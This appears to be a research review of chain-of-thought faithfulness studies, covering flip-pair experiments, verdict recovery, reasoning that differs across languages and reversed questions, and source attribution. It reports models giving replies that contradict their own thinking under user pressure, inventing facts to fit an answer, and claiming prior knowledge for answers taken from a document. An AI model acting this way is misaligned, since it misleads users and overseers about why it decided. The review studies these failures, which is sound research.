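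This matters more for the thinking tokens, which can be much longer. Jeripity Venkata found that the thinking tokens differed more between opposite decisions than the stated reasoning did, but doesn't report their lengths. If MiniLM cut them off, that result compares only their openings.

### Testing whether a reader can recover the decision

The Seki chains have a similarity of 0.916, but their deciding sentences differ enough that a reader could easily tell which chain led to the answer "politician".

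Verdict recovery tests this directly. Experimenters show readers the reasoning without the final answer and ask which decision it led to. If the reasoning is the same for both decisions, readers choosing between two options should be right about half the time. If one sentence reveals the decision, they should do much better, however similar the rest of the text is.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, used this test on models acting as judges. Each judge compared two responses to an instruction, wrote a rationale and then chose a response or declared a tie. Human annotators read 390 of these rationales in English, Norwegian or Urdu, without seeing the instruction or the responses, and identified the preference each expressed. They also read 75 rationales written by people and correctly identified the writer's choice in 99% of them. Two annotators who read the same judge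 rationale agreed 92% of the time.

The most useful cases are those where the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label. The annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales in these cases and the human label from only 2%. For most of the remaining 11%, they said they could not tell. The rationales therefore made the judge's decision clear to readers, even when it was wrong.

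A rationale may state its verdict outright, for example by saying that response A is better. Mikhailov and colleagues checked for this using a model trained to recognise whether one text implies another. The model was less accurate than the annotators, and recovered the judge's wrong verdict from 70% of the same rationales and the human label from 14%. When they masked the explicit preference wording in a larger set of rationales for wrong verdicts, the figures were 59.0% and 22.5%. Much of the information about the verdict therefore seems to lie in the reasons themselves.

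These results concern judgements of quality, where a judge can choose which strengths and weaknesses to mention. A factual question about one person gives less of this choice, so readers might do worse on the flip pairs, but Jeripity Venkata did not test this.

Researchers can also use a model as the reader. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a second model receives a chain of thought and must return the answer the first model reached. Its instructions forbid outside knowledge and tell it to reply that it found no answer if the chain doesn't lead to one. This ban would matter for the flip pairs, because a reader that could use the fact that Seki is an astronomer might give the correct answer regardless of the reasoning in the chain.

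Removing the text in stages could show where the decision becomes visible. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) describes such a test, in which a model answers questions using a chain whose ending has been cut. Accuracy declined smoothly as the cuts grew longer, so the useful information was spread through the chain rather than concentrated in a final statement. On the flip pairs, if accuracy fell to 50% as soon as the last sentence was removed, that would support Jeripity Venkata's view that only a small part of the reasoning changes with the decision. A gradual decline would suggest that the decision also affects which facts the model mentions and how it presents them.

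Verdict recovery shows whether the text contains the decision, but not whether the text helped produce that decision. A skilful post-hoc rationalisation should be easy to match to its answer, because the model wrote it to support that answer.

### Comparing chains step by step

A whole-text score also gives no indication of where two chains differ. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, avoid this by comparing individual steps. They asked six models the same questions in seven languages and compared pairs of chains that reached the same correct answer. Their method has four stages:

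1. Divide each chain into steps and each step into sentences.
2. Score the similarity of every pair of sentences, rescaled so that 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 of a sentence and its translation.
3. Match each step with its closest counterpart in the other chain and average the results in both directions. This gives a structure score from 0 to 1.
4. Check whether the matching steps come in the same order. This gives an order score from −1 to 1.

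Whole-text cosine similarity averaged between 0.770 and 0.857, depending on the model and dataset. Structure scores ranged from 0.502 to 0.629, and order scores from 0.307 to 0.470. The measures use different scales and embedding models, so comparing rankings is fairer. Between 52.1% and 67.3% of the pairs in the top quarter by whole-text similarity were not in the top quarter by structure. If the two rankings were unrelated, 75% would be expected, so a high whole-text score is fairly weak evidence that the steps match. Bilingual annotators' judgements of whether pairs of chains were equivalent agreed with the structure score but not with whole-text similarity.

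The steps that stated the answer matched least well, even though the answers were the same. An average over a whole chain can therefore hide differences in the part that matters most for a decision.

This method would probably match the Seki pair's sentences about astronomy, the comet and the guitar, and give the deciding sentences a lower score. But it relies on embeddings, so it could match a step with its negation. A study of flip pairs would also need a way to detect contradictions, such as human readers or a model trained to recognise agreement and contradiction.

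### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better experiment would keep the question, document and prompt layout the same and change only the line that tells the model to rely on either the document or its own knowledge. It would keep the phrases about sources, treat hedged answers as a third outcome and collect at least 85 flip pairs for each model. Prompts that leave a model close to switching its decision would produce more flips than a simple contrast between two strong instructions.

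The experimenters should also give each model the same prompt many times, at a temperature that lets its answers vary. If some responses follow the document and others reject it, the instruction can't explain the difference. The cause must be random variation in either the reasoning or the answer itself. To tell which, the experimenters can keep one chain of thought fixed and generate the answer from it repeatedly. Combining the repeated runs with the two-prompt comparison gives four groups of pairs: same or different prompt, and same or opposite decision. Comparing these groups separates the effect of the decision from the effect of the prompt.

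To give the similarity scores a scale, writers would produce two new versions of each chain, one that keeps the argument and one that reverses it. Both would be equally close to the original in wording, as in Frias's tests, so the experimenters could see how far the score falls when only the argument changes. The main measure would be whether the verdict can be recovered from the chain when the final answer and any direct statement of it are hidden.

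The last part would test whether the deciding sentence affects the answer. In the Seki pair, the experimenters would replace the sentence about another Seki with the one that rejects the document's claim, leave the facts in place and let the model answer. They would do the reverse with the other chain. This requires control over the text that precedes the answer, so open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick would be the easiest to test.

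| Readers can recover the decision | Swapping the deciding sentence changes the answer | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The reasoning neither shows the decision nor contributes to it through that sentence |
| Yes | No | The sentence justifies a decision that the model reached by another route |
| Yes | Yes | The sentence shows the decision and helps produce the answer |
| No | Yes | The sentence affects the answer in a way that readers cannot see |

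## Other studies that compare reasoning across pairs of answers

The flip pairs in Jeripity Venkata's experiment all concern single facts about obscure subjects. Other researchers have compared pairs of answers to moral dilemmas, exam questions, arithmetic problems and questions about which of two things is bigger or older. In some of their pairs, the reasoning stays much the same while the answer changes. In others, the reasoning changes to suit the answer, or changes while the answer stays the same.

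### Moral verdicts with English and Chinese reasoning

In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they acted wrongly. They told models to reason in English in one run and in Chinese in another. In an appendix, they compared each model's two responses to the same story, keeping the story's language the same. They calculated cosine similarity separately for the thinking tokens and the short explanation in the reply.

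| Pairs of responses | Number | Verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from eight models | 13,017 | 19.3% |
| Quarter with the most similar thinking tokens | 3,255 | 14.5% |
| Pairs that were also in the top quarter for similar explanations | 1,092 | 2.9% |

The middle row includes the 1,092 pairs in the last row. Subtracting them leaves 2,163 pairs with very similar thinking but less similar explanations. The verdict flipped in 439 of these (20.3%), slightly above the rate for all pairs. Very similar thinking therefore hardly indicated a stable verdict unless the explanations were also very similar.

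Li, Kang and De Bie also fitted a regression that predicts the probability of a flip from both similarity scores, the difference in length, the model and the story's language. The coefficient was −0.20 for the thinking and −1.73 for the explanations. With the other variables held constant, a 0.1 rise in similarity lowers the predicted probability of a flip by 2 percentage points for the thinking and 17 points for the explanations. The coefficients are not perfectly comparable, since a difference of 0.1 may be common for one kind of text and rare for the other, but the subtraction above gives a similar result.

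The order of the output explains much of this. The prompt asked for a judgement first and an explanation second, so the model had already given its verdict when it began to explain it. In one published example, a couple took in relatives who had lost their apartment to medical debts, then asked them to stop showering together. The English response found the couple at fault for imposing an unnecessary restriction on guests under extreme stress. The Chinese response found them not at fault because homeowners may set basic rules. The language of the story also changed in this example. Explanations like these will differ whenever the verdicts differ, whatever produced the verdicts. Their close link with the verdicts shows that models write explanations that fit, but it doesn't show that the explanations report what caused the verdicts.

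Comparing English with Chinese makes the scores harder to interpret. In a separate check of the translations, "frenemy" and its Chinese counterpart, literally "plastic sister", scored only 0.43. The Chinese reasoning also had about a quarter as many characters as the English.

Some models also ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. DeepSeek-R1 followed it 74% of the time and Ernie, a Chinese model, 37%. When a model ignores the instruction, both texts in the pair are in Chinese, so the texts are probably more similar and the verdict is less likely to change. Part of the association between similar text and stable verdicts may come from these failures.

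Each model ran once per condition at temperature 0, so the data don't show how often verdicts flip by chance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gives a rough estimate. Four models judged posts from the same forum repeatedly and disagreed with their own earlier verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits to the posts flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The 19.3% in the language experiment is above the 4% to 13% range, even though van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a higher temperature and five possible verdicts instead of two, which both leave more room for disagreement.

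Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the format of the prompt, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Verdicts under different structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time, so the findings about explanations written after a verdict may not apply to those written before one.

### Correct thinking followed by a wrong answer

The similarity scores in the language experiment can show that two chains look alike, but not which verdict either one supports. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, instead checked which answer the thinking reached and whether the reply gave the same one. They asked a question, then had the user push back for eight rounds without new evidence, and sorted the response after each round into one of four groups.

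| | The reply is right | The reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The thinking concludes with the right answer** | Both right | Unfaithful capitulation |
| **The thinking concludes with a wrong answer** | Right despite the thinking | Both wrong |

In one case of unfaithful capitulation, the question was where in the throat tonsillar tissue is found, and the correct option was C. After the user challenged it once, Qwen3-32B worked through the question again in its thinking tokens and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

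Qwen3-32B can run with thinking on or off, so Li, Krishnan and Padman could compare the two modes on the same questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten options per question. A judge model read the thinking without seeing the question or the correct answer, and returned the letter that the thinking concluded with, if any. The researchers then took the questions that the tested model had first answered correctly and later got wrong, and checked whether the reasoning in the first wrong reply still reached the right answer.

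| Questions | Thinking | First wrong replies | Reasoning still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 14.6% |

Li, Krishnan and Padman describe this as causal evidence that reasoning creates the gap between what the model concludes and what it answers. The counts suggest a smaller effect. Thinking raised the number of unfaithful capitulations from 23 of 179 cases (12.8%) to 34 of 67 (50.7%) on the general-knowledge questions, and from 12 to 20 on MMLU-Pro. Cases in which the reasoning failed along with the answer fell by much more, from 156 to 33 on general knowledge and from 70 to 20 on MMLU-Pro. Most of the jump from about 13% to 50% comes from this fall.

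The rate was 55.1% when the general-knowledge questions had no options to choose from, so picking the wrong letter doesn't fully explain the mismatch. On grade-school arithmetic problems it was 32%, though this figure is based on only 25 wrong replies. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that a mismatch is less likely when the answer is a number produced by the last step of the reasoning.

Results for other models come from very few cases. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes its thinking in a separate channel, reasoned correctly in 85.7% of 14 first wrong replies on general knowledge and 52.9% of 17 on MMLU-Pro. For Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers ran with thinking mode off and told to reason within the reply, the figures were 19.0% of 21 and 22.2% of 9. This fits their view that the mismatch depends on a separate channel. However, the 95% interval for the 22.2% figure runs from 6% to 55%, and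 the models differ in many other ways.

The sorting also depends on the judge. When GPT-4o reread the thinking in 100 cases of unfaithful capitulation, it found the same letter as the first reading in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different letter in one. Li, Krishnan and Padman also tried to repair the mismatches by having the model write a new reply that matched the conclusion of its thinking. Final accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on general knowledge and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. They think accuracy fell because, after repeated pressure, the thinking contains the wrong option as well as the right one. Some of the thinking may therefore support the right answer less firmly than a single extracted letter implies.

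To find out where the wrong answers came from, they examined 80 cases of unfaithful capitulation by Qwen3-32B, in all of which the model had given a wrong letter. They placed the opening words of an answer directly after the thinking and measured the probability of each possible next letter. The correct letter was the most probable in 84% of the cases, with an average probability of 0.82.

They infer that something overrides the correct letter at the last moment, perhaps the model's attention to a wrong answer that the user has suggested. This is puzzling, because the next token is selected at random according to these probabilities, with no other step in between, so a letter with a probability of 0.82 should usually appear. These cases may simply be unlucky draws, since the sample includes them only because the reply was wrong, and eight rounds of pressure give many chances for such a draw.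 A second explanation is that the test did not recreate the real context, since a reply may already lean towards another option before it names a letter. Using the model's own opening words gave a similar figure of 86%, which is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The flip-pair study confirmed only one response whose reasoning openly contradicted its answer. It turned up in a search for something else, so there may have been more. Part of the difference is probably due to which text the researchers read. Any reader of the reply would notice a contradiction between the stated reasoning and the answer, but a reply can be consistent in itself and still disagree with the thinking tokens.

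### Reversed comparison questions

Models can give contradictory answers without pressure from a user or a change of language. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X. They did the same for dates, lengths and locations. They tried to remove every question for which a model could give the same answer both ways without contradicting itself, for instance because the two values are equal.

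Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered No. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents and answered No again, although its first argument would have led to Yes. Across 200 responses to each question, it answered No to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

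The answer is "No" in both responses, but the two claims contradict each other. Each chain looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would notice the contradiction only by comparing them.

Models also contradict themselves at random, so Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
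- Across all questions of the same type, such as which book is shorter, the model's answers deviated from an even split between Yes and No by at least 5%.
- The correct answer to the question with lower accuracy was the opposite of the one the model favoured.

As an invented example, a model answers two yes-or-no questions about which of two films came out later, ten times each. The correct answer is No to the first and Yes to the second. The model answers No all ten times to the first and eight times to the second, so its accuracy is 100% on one and 20% on the other, and the pair meets the first condition. If the model also tends to answer No to release-date questions in general, the pair counts as unfaithful. If it tends to answer Yes, the pair does not count, because that tendency can't explain its wrong answers.

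Arcuschin and colleagues took 100 responses per question from eight models with low rates of unfaithful pairs. On average, 76% of the pairs already counted as unfaithful still met the conditions. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of all 4,834 pairs that counted as unfaithful.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
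| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

Models trained to reason at length generally did better, but more thinking did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.04% to 0.25% when its thinking limit was raised to 64,000 tokens. It did not settle on Yes or No in at least one response to 27.1% of the questions under the shorter limit, compared with 6.5% under the longer one. Arcuschin and colleagues read some of these responses and found made-up grounds for an answer in the longer thinking where the shorter thinking had cited a lack of information.

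The lowest rates are uncertain because some ambiguous questions remained after stricter filtering, which had reduced the range across models from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. When one of the researchers checked a sample of the remaining pairs, about 2% still seemed ambiguous. That is higher than DeepSeek R1's rate, so ambiguity could account for all of R1's unfaithful pairs, but not for GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%.

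The reasoning in unfaithful pairs usually changed along with the question. Most often, the model changed its facts, for example by giving a film different release dates in the two responses, and both dates supported the same answer. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of pairs changed the facts but kept the same argument, and a median of 18% changed the argument but kept the same facts, as with the river and the salt flat. In a smaller group, the reasoning was identical in both responses and the model failed to reverse its answer.

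Arcuschin and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation, but they acknowledge that they haven't established whether the answer or the facts came first. A different word order might lead a model to recall a different date, which might then determine the answer. They give two arguments against this explanation. Differences in recall can't explain the opposite answers in pairs where only the argument changes. They also found with probes that a model's internal activations contain some information about its lean towards Yes or No before the reasoning begins. Both arguments support rationalisation in some pairs, but neither shows that it explains the larger group in which the facts change. In that group, a wrong date could help to produce the wrong answer, and the chain would still mislead readers because it omits the influence of the question's wording on the date.

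### The same answer with different reasons

The reasoning can also change when the answer doesn't. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for small changes to a question that spoil a model's reasoning but leave its answer correct. Their method, MATCHA, either adds a few stray tokens to the question or slightly shifts the numbers that represent it inside the model. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and commonsense questions.

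With the stray tokens added, the models gave a correct answer with wrong reasoning on 3.7% to 13.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. For the internal changes, the range was 5.8% to 15.2%. Despite the paper's title, the answers were not very robust. The stray tokens made 30% to 50% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model, so they spoiled the answer far more often than they spoiled the reasoning alone. Much of the damage did not require careful targeting. On grade-school arithmetic problems, random tokens led Llama-3-8B to give a correct answer with wrong reasoning in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for MATCHA.

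The main limitation is that Jiang and colleagues had the models answer first and reason afterwards, so the written reasoning could not have contributed to the answer. They chose this order to keep damage to the reasoning from spreading to the answer. Their results therefore concern explanations given after the fact, and can't show that answers are independent of a chain of thought that comes first. Llama-3-8B got only 16% of the arithmetic problems right before any changes, presumably because it had to answer without working them out.

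One of their examples also doesn't look like rationalisation. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had to add up the balloons of three children, who had 9, 5 and 2. It correctly answered 16, but the stray tokens then led it to count an extra child with 2 balloons, for a total of 18. It then wrote that its calculation did not match the answer it had given. If it had only been rationalising its answer, its calculation would have come to 16.

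In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun and colleagues found that the steps of correct responses in different languages matched only loosely. To test whether translation was the reason, they reworded each question in English and compared the two English chains. The step-by-step scores were higher than those between English and other languages for 272 of 337 questions, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the language made the reasoning diverge further, but this difference is small compared with the remaining gap, since the cross-language averages were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6 and a perfect match would score 1.

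Bilingual annotators attributed the differences between the chains to missing content, coarser or finer steps and a different order, not to wording. Chains also differed more on harder questions. The average step score was 0.526 for questions that a model answered correctly in only two of the seven languages, and 0.579 for those it answered correctly in all seven.

Sun and colleagues stress that a low score is not a failure, since two correct chains can reason differently. Both chains could be faithful if the model worked out its answer differently each time. The researchers did not run the same prompt repeatedly with random sampling, so they can't tell how much the chains would have differed if the question had stayed the same.

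### Why the reasoning changes in some designs and not in others

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | What happened to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeripity Venkata's flip pairs | Model, question and false claim | Conversation and instructions | Stayed similar when the answer flipped |
| Li, Kang and De Bie | Model, story and its language | Language of the reasoning | Thinking was weakly related to the verdict, explanations strongly |
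| Li, Krishnan and Padman | Model and question | Pressure from the user | Still reached the right answer in about half of first wrong replies with thinking on |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Model and the two things compared | Their order in the question | Facts or arguments changed to fit the answer |
| Jiang and colleagues | Model and a correct first answer | Small details of the question | Sometimes became wrong |
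| Sun and colleagues | Model, meaning of the question and correct answer | Language or wording of the question | Steps and their order often differed |

Each of these designs changes something different, so the explanations below are inferences from comparing them. None of the researchers tested these explanations.

One likely factor is whether the prompt gives the model a reason to switch answers. In a flip pair, a document or a user supplies the false answer, so the model can state all the relevant facts it has learned and then defer to that source in one sentence. A reversed question supplies no answer to defer to, so if a model tends to answer No, a coherent response needs facts or arguments that support No.

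The subject also limits how much the reasons can change. A model can say only a few things about a little-known astronomer, and most of them support the same occupation. A family dispute involves several competing considerations, so a model can emphasise the guests' stress or the homeowners' rights without misstating anything. If a model doesn't remember the exact length of an obscure book, it can produce a figure that supports whichever answer it gives.

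The position of the text also matters. An explanation written after a verdict serves to justify it, and in the moral dilemmas these explanations changed with the verdict far more than the thinking did. The balloon example shows that this tendency has exceptions. Thinking tokens can conflict with the answer without making the reply incoherent.

Finally, Arcuschin and colleagues checked which facts and arguments each chain contained, whereas Jeripity Venkata compared whole texts with an embedding model. A different release date would barely change the embedding, even though it decides the answer, so by that measure much of the reasoning in the reversed questions might also appear to have stayed the same.

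## Reciting knowledge and justifying a decision

Jeripity Venkata attributes the similarity of the flip pairs to knowledge recitation, which stays stable because the model knows the same things whatever it decides. Decision justification changes, but it consists only of a few remarks about sources and a confidence rating, which make the recited facts look like an argument. For example, the model might write that "the new information is consistent" when it follows the document, or that "this contradicts my knowledge" when it rejects the document.

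Jeripity Venkata inferred the two parts from similarity scores and examples, without sorting each chain's sentences. Sorting them matters because decision justification mixes reasons for a choice with statements about where the answer came from, and a chain can contain either kind without the other.

### Which sentences have to change

Suppose a model has to name the birthplace of Ilse Varga, an invented painter. It learned Szeged in training, but a document in the prompt gives Vienna. The table shows two invented responses, one for each answer.

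| Label | Response that answers Vienna | Response that answers Szeged | Has to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Ilse Varga was a Hungarian landscape painter. | The same | No |
| Recitation | She studied in Szeged and first exhibited there in 1931. | The same | No |
| Attribution | I remember Szeged as her birthplace, but the document says Vienna. | The same | No |
| Weighing | Painters often train far from home, and my memory of minor artists is unreliable. | Painters often train close to home, and the document gives no source for its claim. | Yes |
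| Attribution | I am relying on the document. | I am relying on my memory. | Yes |
| Conclusion | She was born in Vienna. | She was born in Szeged. | Yes |

The weighing has to change because the evidence cannot favour both cities. The second attribution has to change because it names the source of the answer, whereas the first only reports what each source contains. The recited facts should stay the same, since Varga studied in Szeged whatever the model decides. When Arcuschin and colleagues reversed their comparison questions, the changing facts made the reasoning suspicious. We would therefore expect an honest model to produce similar recitations, so the evidence of a problem has to come from the other sentences.

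Real sentences are harder to label. *Thought Anchors* (2025) sorts the sentences of a chain into eight categories, including fact retrieval and stating the final answer. None is specifically for weighing one source against another. The closest is uncertainty management, which covers confusion and backtracking. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats retrieval and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, based on how much a model has to transform the information it uses. The claim that painters often train far from home falls somewhere in between, because the model recites a general fact to discount a specific one.

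Claude's suggestion that there might be a second Tsutomu Seki, a politician, is also hard to label. It would reconcile the document with what Claude knew, but the published excerpt gives no reason to think the question was about the politician.

### Why shared facts cannot explain the choice

Someone who asks why the model answered Vienna usually wants to know why it chose Vienna rather than Szeged. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that only a particular kind of cause answers such a question. In one of his examples, a drought and the government's failure to build up food reserves both cause a famine in India. The drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

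Lipton argues that to explain a contrast, we typically cite a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had the disease. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it can't explain why he developed paresis and Jones didn't.

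The facts about Varga appear in both responses, so they cannot by themselves explain why the answers differ, just as syphilis cannot by itself explain a difference between the two men who both had it. They may still have helped to produce both answers. A difference between the texts can explain the different answers only if it is also a cause of them. If the model would have answered Vienna whatever it wrote about painters' training, the sentence about training does not explain that answer, even though it appears in only one response.

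Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when two cases differ in several ways. The two responses in a flip pair differ in both prompt and reasoning, which raises two questions. The first is why the model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other, and the change of prompt is probably a large part of the answer. The second is why the model chose one answer rather than the other within a single response. We can reasonably expect a chain of thought to answer only the second question, since the model has no access to the other run. The second question is also harder for Lipton's account, which works well only when there are two actual cases to compare.

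### Two judges with the same facts

Explanations for opposite decisions can contain the same facts and still be faithful. Two judges might hear the same eviction case, in which the tenant paid on time for nine years and then paid three weeks late, and the lease allows eviction for any late payment. Both judges recite these facts. One orders the eviction because the lease is clear, and the other refuses because the breach is minor. Their written rulings could be almost identical and still accurately describe how each judge decided.

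This is a good reply to anyone who treats a shared recitation as proof of unfaithfulness. It doesn't conflict with Lipton's argument, because the difference in how the judges weigh the facts explains their two decisions. Without the sentence about the lease or the breach, the written rulings would no longer explain those decisions.

However, the two judges may hold different standards, whereas a flip pair comes from one model. If one judge ruled both ways on the same facts, we would want to know what had changed. In a faithful ruling, the judge would explain this, for instance by mentioning that a higher court had told them to excuse minor breaches. Similarly, a model reasoning faithfully in the flip-pair experiment would acknowledge that the prompt warned of errors in the document.

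Neither response about Varga contains anything of this kind. The model uses the claim that painters often train far from home to discount Szeged, and the claim that they often train close to home to support it. Each claim is reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model produced whichever one fit its answer.

A chain of thought therefore fails to explain a choice between two answers if any of the following is true:

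- It moves from the facts to the conclusion without giving a reason to prefer one answer.
- The reason it gives supports the other answer, or supports both equally.
- The reason has no effect on the answer, so replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged.
- It credits the answer to a source that did not produce it.

Readers can often spot a missing or unsuitable reason in a single response. Testing whether a reason affected the answer requires an experiment, such as swapping the deciding sentences. Checking whether the answer came from the document the model credits requires some evidence of what the model would have answered without it.

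### Whether recitation is idle

Reciting knowledge can help a model find the answer even if the recitation cannot explain the choice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had models write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. They compare this to a student who doesn't know the tenth decimal of π but can recite 3.1415926535 and read off the 5. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the model PaLM-62B gave exactly the right answer 20.5% of the time when it answered directly, 23.7% with a chain of thought and 26.5% with recited passages. The last two figures are the fairest to compare, because both come from sampling 20 responses and taking the most common answer.

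To find out why this helps, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested models that can run with or without reasoning. They asked mostly about single facts, which leave little to work out in steps. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% correctly without reasoning, and 26.2% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit in 2023 when they used dots as filler, so models trained to reason may have learned to use the extra computation that filler allows.

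The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the same model with reasoning turned off. The model did much better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, and with filler it named the seventh. When given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra.

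On the same set of questions, the model was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared responses to the same question. They did not insert the false facts themselves, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the test with the list of kings.

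Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it, without reasoning, when shown the passage leading up to it. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them.

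In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with at most 20% of those that were not stored. This suggests that the models were mostly retrieving facts rather than inferring them from others. Reasoning also helped more with rare facts, improving Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and by 11.3 points for those from the most-viewed fifth. The flip pairs all concern obscure subjects, so their recitations may well have helped the models remember the correct answers.

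Training can make this kind of reasoning more useful. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), prompting GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall score by just over one point on two sets of questions. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised the score by 9.9 points on one of those sets.

Recitation can also affect how a model handles premises that contradict known facts. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), which studies reasoning from such premises, the most influential steps were mainly those in which the model retrieved facts or expressed uncertainty. When a prompt had the model first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and computation became more influential, and accuracy improved. Reciting what it knows may therefore lead a model to rely more on its own knowledge and less on what the prompt asks it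 to assume.

Even so, text can help cause an answer without explaining it. The clearest example is the repeated "Let me think.", which raised accuracy but gave no reasons. The list of Nepalese kings is more informative, but if a document had named someone other than Birendra, a reader could not tell from the list why the model accepted or rejected that name.

### Measuring knowledge and inference separately

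*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) describes a way to score these two contributions in medical reasoning. GPT-4o first splits a response into steps. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose facts agree with medical textbooks. Information gain measures how much the steps help to predict the correct answer:

average gain = (1/t) × Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

Here t is the number of steps and PPLᵢ is the perplexity of the correct answer after step i. Perplexity measures how unexpected the answer is, and for a one-token answer it equals 1 divided by the answer's probability. A step that raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore lowers the perplexity from 4 to 2, for a gain of 2.

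A step can be true but contribute nothing to the answer, or contain a false claim and still make the correct answer more likely. Training on example solutions improved the medical models' Knowledge Index but reduced average information gain by more than a third, partly because it added redundant steps. A chain can contain more correct knowledge while each step, on average, does less to support the answer.

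To be useful for flip pairs, this method would have to track the answer the model gave, which may be wrong, and take the probabilities from the model that wrote the chain. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* takes them from a separate model, so its score measures whether a step would help another model reach the answer. In the Varga example, the facts about her studies should favour Szeged in both responses, and the weighing sentence should then shift the probability towards Vienna in one of them. If Vienna became likely only when the model stated its conclusion, the weighing sentence would have contributed little.

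### Crediting the right source

A model that follows a document but claims it already knew the answer gives a false account of its choice. Jeripity Venkata's search for such claims flagged 3.6% to 15.2% of the responses that followed the document, depending on the model, with Llama the highest. These rates are upper bounds because about 40% of the flags were false alarms, mostly from models using a phrase such as "I know" while assessing the distractor. The paper gives the number of responses searched as both 2,763 and 2,263, but the counts for the eight models add up to 2,263.

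The rates may be higher when the model has a real choice. About two-thirds of these responses come from the condition in which the prompt restricted the model to the document, which left it little reason to claim independent knowledge. The paper does not break the figures down by condition, but of the 363 responses in which Llama followed the document, roughly 195 must come from that condition. In the most extreme case, all 55 or so flagged responses came from the remaining 170, and the rate among those would be about a third, or a fifth after allowing for false alarms. The search would also miss a chain that adopts the document's answer without crediting any source.

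Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured such omissions by asking models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. They then removed the user's suggestion and asked the question four more times. A suggestion counted as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it, but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. Nine of eleven frontier models named influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named them in 71% of cases, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its statements were little help in identifying which suggestions had influenced it.

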